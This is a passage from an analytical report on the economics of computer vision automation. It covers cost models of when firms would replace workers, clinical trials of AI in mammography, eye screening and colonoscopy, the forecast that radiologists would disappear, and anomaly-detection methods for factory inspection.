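2. The system costs $1,765,000 + 4.546 × $242,840, or about $2.87 million.
3. One baker's checking costs $48,000 × 1.449 × 0.06, or $4,173 a year, which comes to about $18,970 over five years.
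4. Dividing the cost of the system by the cost of one baker's checking gives a break-even point of about 151 bakers.

The paper also has a "bare-bones" version, in which data and computing are free and two engineers build the system for $165,000 and maintain it for $122,840 a year. That system costs about $723,000 over five years and breaks even at 38 bakers.

The $48,000 may already include benefits, in which case step 3 counts them twice. The original paper calls it a typical salary, but Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary for general readers by members of the same team, calls it average annual compensation, which normally includes benefits. Official data fit the Brookings description better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the mean wage of American bakers at $32,300 in May 2021, and adding benefits at the paper's rate would bring that to about $47,000.

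| | Full engineering project | Bare-bones project |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost over five years | $2.87 million | $0.72 million |
| Break-even if $48,000 is the wage | 151 bakers | 38 bakers |
| Break-even if $48,000 includes benefits | 219 bakers | 55 bakers |

Either way, the thresholds are far beyond a neighbourhood bakery but within reach of an industrial one. Spread over five years, the full project costs about $631,000 a year and the bare-bones one about $159,000. A firm has to spend more than that each year on pay for a task before a system of its own would save money. Few tasks cost that much, because a firm's staff do many different things and looking is usually a small part of each job.

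This is why firm size matters so much in the results. The median American employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost none of the visual work is worth automating. In a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, less than a tenth is worth automating. The share reaches about 85% only in a firm the size of Walmart, which has 1.6 million American employees.

### How much would cheaper systems change?

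Svanberg and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time. Cutting engineering costs by four-fifths, halving the price of data or lowering the accuracy required raised the share of pay for visual work that is worth automating from 23% to at most 33%. If each system were worth twice as much as the workers it replaced, the share would be 30%. Under the bare-bones assumptions, where data and computing are free but every firm still has to hire two engineers for each task, it rises only to 49%, or 0.79% of all pay.

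Some tasks cost a large employer so much that a $100 million vision system would be worth buying, while others would not justify a $1,000 one. Between these extremes, each tenfold fall in price makes roughly the same additional share of work profitable to automate, so prices must fall exponentially for automation to grow steadily.

The team also simulated falling costs over time. If the total cost of a system halved every year from 2022, half of the exposed pay would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be under half in 2042. Computing gets cheaper by about 22% a year, according to the estimate the team used. But once computing is cheap, it makes up little of the total cost, and further savings have to come from data and staff. Engineers' pay has been rising, and when Li and colleagues updated the engineering costs to 2024, they raised them by 21.5%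 to keep up with wages in technical services. Engineering could still get cheaper if the same work took fewer hours, which Svanberg and colleagues say might happen with better developer tools.

In the fastest of these simulations, machines take over at most 6–8% of the pay for visual tasks in a year. For comparison, 11% of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year from 2017 to 2019, while slightly more new ones appeared. Because the first figure is a share of pay for visual tasks and the second is a share of all jobs, the comparison shows only that replacing workers in this way would be gradual by the standards of the ordinary labour market.

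### Letting a person finish the work

In the model described so far, firms either replace the worker on a task completely or not at all. Partial automation, with a person finishing the work, could make many more systems worth buying, because the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive.

Li and colleagues let each firm choose how accurate its system should be. With a system in place, the firm's cost for a task is

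$$\left[\,\delta(1-r) + (1-\delta)\,\right]W + \kappa$$

*W* is what the firm used to pay people for the task, δ is the visual share of the work, *r* is the share of the visual work that the system takes over, and κ is the cost of the system. If a truck inspection is 80% visual and a system does 90% of the visual work, people still do the other 10% and all the non-visual work, which together make up 28% of the original job. Making the system more accurate raises *r*, but it also raises κ, slowly at first and then steeply. The firm improves the system until further accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves. For some tasks that point is beyond human accuracy and the firm automates all the visual work, while for others it is below human accuracy and a person finishes the work. If even the cheapest combination of system and remaining labour costs more than *W*, the firm doesn't buy a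 system.

Li and colleagues find that if each firm builds its own systems, only 10.8% of exposed pay is worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. This is despite the option of partial automation, which should, all else equal, make more automation worthwhile. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, and the savings would go to a few very large ones.

The figure is lower than the earlier 23% because other assumptions changed too.

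| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work counted as exposed | The whole of each visual task | The visual share of each task |
| Accuracy required | The worst a qualified worker could have | What workers typically achieve |
| Engineering cost | $1.77 million, then $243,000 a year | $2.14 million, then $295,000 a year |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Wage data | 2022 | 2024 |
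| Choices open to the firm | All or nothing | Any degree of automation |
| Exposed pay worth automating, one system per firm | 23% | 10.8% |
| Exposed pay worth automating, one system for the whole economy | 88% | 99.6% |

Several of these changes make automation harder to justify. Counting only the visual share of a task reduces the savings but not the cost of the engineers. Requiring typical accuracy sets a higher bar than requiring the worst tolerable accuracy. The second paper's standard assumption is retraining every two months, which the first paper tested as a pessimistic case. The calculations do not separate these effects, so the fall from 23% to 10.8% cannot be attributed to any one of them.

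The visual shares are themselves estimates, plausible but rough. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, worked examples and asked it to break each task down and rate the importance of its visual and non-visual parts. In one example, marking school work was four parts visual to eleven parts reasoning, reading and data entry. Five researchers checked the model's answers.

If all the firms in an industry shared their vision systems, the occupations most affected would include airport security screeners, who would hand over 24% of their working time, and gambling surveillance officers, who would hand over 17%. Most of the screeners' visual tasks have ten categories or fewer, and the systems would take over almost all of their visual work. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on exposed tasks but would hand over only about 6%, because classifying animals involves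 some 260 categories, which makes high accuracy expensive.

Lifeguards and ski patrollers, at 14%, are a more doubtful case. The model uses the rate at which workers err and treats every error alike, so a missed swimmer counts no more than a false alarm. Li and colleagues list systems for weighing errors by their consequences as future work. Until then, the results are more convincing for bags and brackets than for tasks where a single miss can be fatal.

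### Sharing one system among many firms

The bakery's problem would disappear if one company developed a system and sold its use to thousands of bakeries, an arrangement known as AI-as-a-service. This would spread the engineering cost over all the bakers in the country.

If a single system did each task for the whole economy, 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating in the first model and 99.6% in the second. Most of the gain would come from more limited sharing. Li and colleagues find that 96.7% would be worth automating if firms shared systems only within their own industry group, such as bakeries or hospitals. They argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, but this holds mainly for firms that build their own systems. With one system for the whole economy, tasks accounting for 95.8% of exposed pay would be fully automated. Even when firms share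 systems only within industry groups and choose partial automation, the system does 93% of the visual work on average.

These figures are upper limits, as Li and colleagues point out for the economy-wide case. Both models assume that a system which works for one customer will work for the next at almost no extra cost, but the evidence on distribution shift suggests otherwise. When Chapagai and colleagues moved chest X-ray networks between hospitals, the old decision thresholds stopped working well. A vendor would have to test and adjust such a system at each site, and neither model includes a cost per site. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that a network that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound pictures, although the database treats the two as one task.

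They see two further obstacles. Persuading many firms to adopt an outside service takes salespeople and time, and only about a fifth of attempts to sell software to large companies succeed, according to a sales blog they cite. The firms that do the work also own the pictures needed for training and may not want to give them to an outsider. An early version of the research, Svanberg (2023), *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, found that data was the main cost of a vision system. This would favour large firms that already collect pictures in the course of their business.

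Some shared services exist. NavTech built a tool for classifying diamonds, and the chipmaker Nvidia set up a platform for self-driving cars on which companies pool data. Diamonds suit a shared tool because graders everywhere look at much the same object. In a simulation by Svanberg and colleagues, automation becomes substantial within a decade if the number of workers a typical system serves grows by 20% a year, but takes several decades if that number grows by 5%.

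As a shared service grows, its cost per customer falls and it collects more data. Brookings warns that some of these markets could become natural monopolies, with room for only one provider. The 88% figure assumes competitive prices, so a monopolist that raised prices would slow the automation that sharing made possible.

Replacing people with vision systems in every task on the list would affect only a small part of the economy. Li and colleagues estimate that the work that could be automated accounts for under 4% of all US pay, even if one system served everyone. They do not explain how this relates to the earlier total of 1.6%, which should have shrunk once they stopped counting the non-visual parts of tasks. For the route on which savings add up across the economy, this small share of pay matters more than the 23%, because cheaper systems cannot raise it.

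### How far to trust the estimates

The surveys behind both papers date from 2023. The accuracy that an inspector needs has probably changed little since then, but the cost estimates are more out of date. The first paper's computing costs are for a network designed in 2014, and pretrained models such as DINOv3 and SAM 3 have since reduced the number of labels that many tasks need. But the bare-bones version already assumes that labels are free and still reaches only 49%. Better pretraining can therefore raise that figure only if it also saves engineers' time or makes a system easier to share.

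Svanberg and colleagues expected pretrained models to lower costs without replacing specialised ones. They saw progress in vision models slowing at the time, and they thought outside developers would lack the data for some tasks. For example, one manufacturer wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They argued that no outside developer would have enough pictures to recognise every product of every such firm. The argument about data has held up better, although the manufacturer might now need far fewer pictures of each part.

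The cost model's treatment of accuracy is a weak point. About 40% of the tasks require more than 95% accuracy, but the data behind the formula for the cost of accuracy included no system that accurate, so the estimates for those tasks are extrapolated along a very steep curve. The team tried curves from other studies, which did not substantially change the overall result. The respondents are another source of error because, as the researchers concede, they may have had only a vague idea of how often people in their job make mistakes.

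In one check against actual events, Svanberg and colleagues compared their scores with the risk of unemployment in broad groups of occupations from 2010 to 2020. The scores explained 10.9% of the variation, more than any of the earlier measures they tested, most of which explained less than 3%. But in the survey they cite, fewer than 6% of American firms used AI, so vision systems can hardly have caused much of that unemployment. The scores may pick out jobs that were vulnerable for other reasons.

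The models also assume that vision systems replace existing tasks one for one. In practice a firm might gain by running a third shift, because a camera does not need sleep, or lose something because a camera cannot sweep the floor when work is slow. The team argues that such effects would have to be very large to matter, since doubling the value of a system only raises the share from 23% to 30%. That argument is good for the next few years and for firms that otherwise carry on as before. But the team also notes that adjustments can matter much more in the longer run, as they did with electricity. A model that holds every task fixed would have missed what factories gained from the new layouts that electricity allowed.

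Both papers also leave out new uses, those for which nobody is currently paid, because they value a system by the pay it saves. For example, a factory whose inspectors look at one bracket in fifty could photograph all of them, but the system's estimated value would include only the savings on the inspectors' time. Such uses may be common. Svanberg and colleagues cite a study of AI start-ups in which 98% built products to enhance what customers could do, while only half helped customers to reduce labour costs.

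Quality is the remaining gap. Svanberg and colleagues accept that some systems already outperform people, for example in reading certain medical scans. They argue that this rarely changes when automation happens, because a system that beats people costs much more than one that matches them, so a firm that can afford the better system could have afforded the matching one earlier. The argument works if labour savings are the only benefit, but it fails where avoiding errors is worth more than the time of the people doing the task. A hospital may have good reason to buy a scan reader that catches a cancer a year sooner, even if it saves no labour costs.

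## What has computer vision changed in medicine?

Breast screening has had the most thorough tests of whether neural networks that read scans help to find cancers sooner. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, read each one. Screening finds a cancer in about five women per thousand, so nearly all the mammograms they read show no cancer.

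### A trial with 105,934 women

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in the south-west of the country between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Once a woman's mammograms were ready, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

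In the AI group, a specialised system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its Dutch maker had developed it with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The rule works because examinations that score 10 contain most of the cancers that screening finds (87–90% in earlier studies of the same version).

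The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists looked at the marks after first reading the examination without them. They had instructions to recall for more tests the 1% of women with the highest scores, unless the alarm was obviously false. In the terms of the cost models, this is partial automation, because the software replaced most second readings but a person still read every examination.

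| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared breast cancer screening with and without AI in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (6.4 per thousand women, against 5.0), with no significant rise in false alarms. About 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 26% in the other group.

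The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Fewer readings could easily have missed more of them, so the trial needed to rule out a serious increase. It used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the harm of missed cancers against the reduction in reading. At the standard group's rate, this would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

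Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so reading with AI passed the test.

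The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten. Much of the coverage nevertheless claimed a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), for instance, reported that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That figure comes from 11 fewer cases among some 53,000 women.

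The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of that difference may be chance. Any other extra cases are either tumours that also exist in the other group and will be diagnosed later, or growths that would never have caused harm. Diagnosing such growths is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does the patient no good.

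The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, most small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of these 23 were high-grade, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The next screening rounds will provide better evidence, since real early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

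The trial cannot show whether AI-supported reading saves lives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance, notes that neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis was an outcome in any of the trial's three reports. The trial also covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), praised the design but noted that nobody had yet evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

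### Breast screening outside a trial

German screening centres had meanwhile started using a different system, Vara, in everyday work. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read their mammograms. Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

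Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every examination independently, so the software did not replace either of them. It helped by tagging more than half of the examinations as normal and by providing a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, an alert marked the suspicious area so that the radiologist could reconsider. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

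After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%. The recall rate hardly changed. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old program for the difficult ones, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The correction held up under several checks, including a simulated placebo, but a result that depends this much on a correction is weaker than one from a randomised trial.

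Most of the additional cancers were in situ. The rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per thousand, while that of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in the German results than in the Swedish ones.

The two studies still agree that radiologists who use a specialised system find more cancers without recalling many more healthy women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, lists two further prospective studies. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist working with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did.

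Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions had already started to use AI. She described the barrier to entry as low because the software only has to connect to existing computer systems. Breast screening also has several features that make AI more economical in the cost models: the task is the same everywhere, one supplier can serve many hospitals, and the images already exist.

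### Eye screening without a doctor

In a few uses, the software gives the result without a clinician checking the image. The longest-established of these is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. The disease is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. Doctors can usually prevent sight loss if they find the damage early, but many people with diabetes never have their retinas examined.

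In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient needs a specialist. In its main trial of 900 patients, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA has since cleared two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

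EyeArt has the largest body of evidence. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) summarises a pooled analysis of 17 studies with 162,695 examinations, which put EyeArt's sensitivity at 95% and its specificity at 81%. In England, about 12% of people screened have retinopathy serious enough to refer. Among a thousand people screened there, a system with this accuracy would correctly refer 116 and wrongly refer 167, so about 41% of its referrals would be right. If no human reader checked these referrals, all 283 people would go to an eye specialist.

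Very few American patients with diabetes have had their eyes screened by autonomous AI. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy in the US* (Hutton, 2024) describes a search of the records of 62 healthcare organisations for the billing code that covers this screening. From 2021 to 2023, the code accounted for 3,440 of 154,136 cases of eye imaging in people with diabetes, or 2.2%. Fewer than one in a thousand patients with diabetes had the test. Its use stayed flat over the period, at about 58 per 100,000 patients, while remote screening with human readers nearly tripled.

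These records may understate the total, because they do not cover the whole population and many of the cameras are in community clinics that serve poorer patients. The maker of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, but it could still be reaching only a small fraction of the tens of millions of Americans with diabetes.

Uptake has been slow partly because of money. The national payment rate in 2023 was $40.28 per autonomous test, more than the $29.14 paid when a physician interpreted the pictures. But a clinic has to use that payment to cover the camera and the work of connecting it to its records, and a small practice with few diabetic patients would need years to recover the expense. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company behind LumineticsCore, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI in Ophthalmology* (2025) that payment had been rising for two years.

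Where clinics do use autonomous screening, the main gain is that more people get tested. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered an AI test on the spot completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that autonomous testing was associated with more at-risk patients seeing an eye specialist. Testing more people is one of the new uses that the cost models leave out. Most of these tests don't replace a specialist's work, because the patient would not otherwise have been examined.

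England's national diabetic eye screening programme, which uses human graders, has achieved more than autonomous software has in the United States. It screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, 83% of those invited. By 2009–10, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. The programme produced this result through invitations, photographs and referrals, years before deep learning reached the clinic.

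AI could make an eye-screening programme cheaper, depending on which product the programme bought. One evaluation ran eight systems on the same 201,438 screening visits in London. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with healthy eyes. Used nationally, the best system would remove the need for human grading in 77% of visits, and the worst in 26%. The estimated saving is £8 million to £10 million a year, or about £4 per person screened. In a similar test of seven systems on pictures from American veterans' hospitals, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, a much wider spread than buyers would expect from the makers' own trials. Scotland has used automated sorting since 2011, but most national programmes have not adopted it.

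### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Software that checks for mistakes might make doctors less attentive. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, benign growths that can become cancer. Vision systems draw a box around suspected growths on the live video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

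AI systems for colonoscopy help while in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. However, the American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against these systems because the evidence on cancers and deaths was so uncertain. Zhou's unit at Stanford saw no improvement in a three-month test and stopped using its system.

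The worry that doctors lose skill when they use AI comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which Zhou reviews. Four Polish centres introduced a detection system in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

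Other differences might explain the fall, because the study was observational and the patients before and after were not quite alike. After the researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the paper gave no figures for how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

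A Norwegian study designed to look for the same effect did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

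| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they had AI. After adjustment for the mix of patients, these doctors did no better or worse once AI was removed than they had at the start. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth, but not with a fall as large as the one in Poland.

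The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors might rely on the software while it is part of their routine and recover once they stop using it. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest growths, where the software makes the most difference and a lapse in attention would show up first. Sánchez fairly describes the loss of skill as a signal from a single study.

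Sánchez gives equal attention to the related danger that doctors will follow the software's mistakes. In an experiment with mammograms, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the software's suggestions were wrong. Having a doctor check the software's work is therefore a less reliable safeguard than it seems, even if the doctor's own skill is intact.

### The forecast that radiologists would disappear

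In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, radiology is the best available test of whether specialised vision systems can replace a profession, because its images are digital, its archives are large and its findings are comparatively well defined.

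According to Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), the FDA has cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all the AI medical devices it has authorised. Demand for radiologists has nevertheless stayed high. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiology was the second-best-paid specialty, with an average income of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, and that the clinic was using hundreds of AI models.

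One reason is that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images, according to a time study that Mousa cites. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and teach. If AI cut all image reading by the 44% seen in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time. That estimate is too high, because the trial saved second readings and most scans are read only once. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support improved detection, but there was no second reading to save.

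The hours saved in breast screening are also fewer than the percentage suggests. The AI group in Sweden needed about 48,400 fewer readings. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read an examination that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds to read the others. At those speeds, the Swedish saving comes to between 500 and 900 hours over 20 months, or roughly a fifth to a third of one full-time post. This estimate is rough because it applies German reading times to Swedish readings, and the Swedish count includes readings at meetings where radiologists discuss doubtful cases. But it shows why a screening unit would find the time useful but could not dismiss many people.

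Accuracy also limits how much work hospitals are willing to hand over to neural networks. Chapagai and colleagues found that a network that read X-rays well where it was trained can perform worse at another hospital. Many products also look for only one or a few conditions, whereas a radiologist who reads a chest scan for pneumonia is expected to notice a fractured rib or an early tumour too. A hospital could buy dozens of separate products and still need someone to look for the conditions they don't cover.

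Liability and payment rules also keep a human involved. When software only advises, the doctor who signs the report remains responsible for it. Abramoff says that when software decides alone, medical liability falls on its creator. The maker of LumineticsCore has accepted that liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A company would take on much more risk by doing the same for software that read all kinds of scans. Mousa reports that American regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for fully autonomous radiology. Germany's screening guideline requires two radiologists.

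Finally, demand for scan reading keeps growing. National and international guidelines have recently extended breast screening to women in their forties and early seventies, which Eisemann and colleagues expect to increase the workload. Cheaper reading may also encourage doctors to order more scans. As demand grows, AI can do a larger share of the work without reducing the number of human readers.

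Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing of his forecast but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist working with AI to do most of the interpretation.

A stronger argument is that the replacement of radiologists has only been delayed. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations that Vara tagged as normal, the reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. If those figures are right, radiologists now keep more of this work because of a guideline than because of any shortcoming of the software. Guidelines can change, and a shortage of radiologists gives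 health services a reason to change them. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

Medicine is also slow to adopt things that work. J. Peter Campbell, an ophthalmologist who spoke alongside Abramoff, said it usually takes 17 years to go from knowing that something works to using it widely. The first convincing results in medical imaging came around 2016, so wide use would come around 2033. Employment so far is therefore weak evidence about employment in the 2030s.

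Medical imaging offers evidence about how AI would replace human readers. Autonomous reading of medical images has advanced one narrow task at a time, starting with tasks where most images are normal and the next step is simply a referral. Each task needs its own trial, authorisation and payment rate. Radiology could lose its routine screening work in this way and still employ as many people, if there were enough other work to fill the time.

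### What would happen if the systems were switched off

One test of a transformation is whether a motivated group could reverse it. Breast screening in southern Sweden could return to two readers per mammogram if the programme had the 500 to 900 hours of radiologists' time this would take. English eye screening would lose nothing from a reversal, because people still grade the pictures. The American clinics that offer autonomous eye tests would have to go back to referring patients, and fewer would be examined. This would be a real loss to those patients but hardly an upheaval.

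Two developments would make the change harder to undo. Doctors could permanently lose the skill that the software supplies, so that hospitals could not simply switch it off, but the Norwegian results are evidence against this, at least for colonoscopy. Countries could also train fewer radiologists because they expected AI to read scans, and would then depend on it within a decade or so, but the United States is training more radiologists.

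Medicine as a whole has therefore not yet reached the narrowly transformative level. Specialised vision systems have made breast screening better at finding cancer and reduced the work of reading scans. The benefit is considerable, but it is limited to one service, and nobody yet knows how many lives it will save.

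## What has computer vision changed in manufacturing?

Factories had cameras on their production lines decades before deep learning, so neural networks compete with older software as well as human inspectors. On a line that makes steel brackets, for example, a sensor detects each bracket and triggers a camera. A computer analyses the picture, and an air jet or robot arm removes the bracket if it fails. This often has to happen within a fraction of a second.

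Much of the engineering in visual inspection goes into the lighting. Lighting a bracket from behind produces a sharp silhouette that reveals a bent edge or a blocked hole. Dark-field lighting, which comes from a low angle, leaves a smooth surface dark and makes scratches look bright.

Before deep learning, engineers wrote the inspection rules by hand. One rule might count the pixels across a hole in a bracket and reject the bracket if the hole is too narrow. Another might compare each picture with a picture of a perfect part and reject large differences. Such rules are fast, easy to explain and still a good choice for measuring dimensions. They work badly on wood, cloth or rough castings, where no two good parts look the same. A rule strict enough to catch a fine crack in wood also rejects pieces with harmless grain.

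A classifier trained on labelled pictures copes better with natural variation, but it needs examples of defects, and a well-run factory produces few of them. The defects also vary. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) tested inspection methods for the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel. One of its data sets, VAD, shows a single product with more than 20 types of real defect. Two methods trained on 1,000 pictures of defective parts from VAD had AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.890, while the best method trained only on good parts reached 0.880.

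### Learning only from good parts

Software that learns only from good parts and flags whatever differs from them performs anomaly detection. PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced, is a widely used example and needs no training in the usual sense. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a simple version of it, which works as follows:

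1. Engineers photograph 200 to 300 good parts.
2. A network pretrained on ImageNet processes each picture with its weights frozen. The software reads the network's middle layers, because the last layers are too closely tied to ImageNet's own categories. Each picture becomes 784 patches, and a list of numbers describes each patch and its surroundings.
3. This gives some 200,000 descriptions, too many to search quickly. The software keeps a smaller set, called the memory bank, by repeatedly adding the description that is furthest from all those already in it. Unusual but acceptable patches therefore stay in the bank.
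4. For a new part, the software compares each of the 784 patches with the nine most similar entries in the bank and averages the nine distances.
5. The largest of the 784 averages becomes the score of the whole part.

In symbols, the score of a picture *x* is

$$s(x)=\max_{p\,\in\,P(x)}\;\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\lVert p-m_i(p)\rVert$$

where *P(x)* is the set of patches in the picture and *m₁(p)* to *m₉(p)* are the nine entries closest to patch *p*. Because the formula takes the maximum, one strange patch is enough to reject a part, which suits small cracks. The same distances form a map that shows an inspector where to look.

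Someone still has to choose the threshold, usually without any defective parts to test it on. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in the same family that sets aside an eighth of the pictures of good parts for setting the threshold. This is the distance that 95% of the patches in those pictures stay below, multiplied by a safety factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

Anomaly detection flags any difference, even a harmless drop of oil. It also struggles with what Baitieva and colleagues call logical defects, such as a missing screw or a component in the wrong place, because each visible patch of the part may look normal and the fault shows only in the arrangement.

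### Why near-perfect benchmark scores fell

Researchers have mostly compared these methods on MVTec AD, a benchmark that the German machine-vision company MVTec released in 2019. It covers 15 products and textures, with 3,629 pictures of good items for training and 1,725 pictures for testing. Scores rose until the best methods differed by less than a percentage point.

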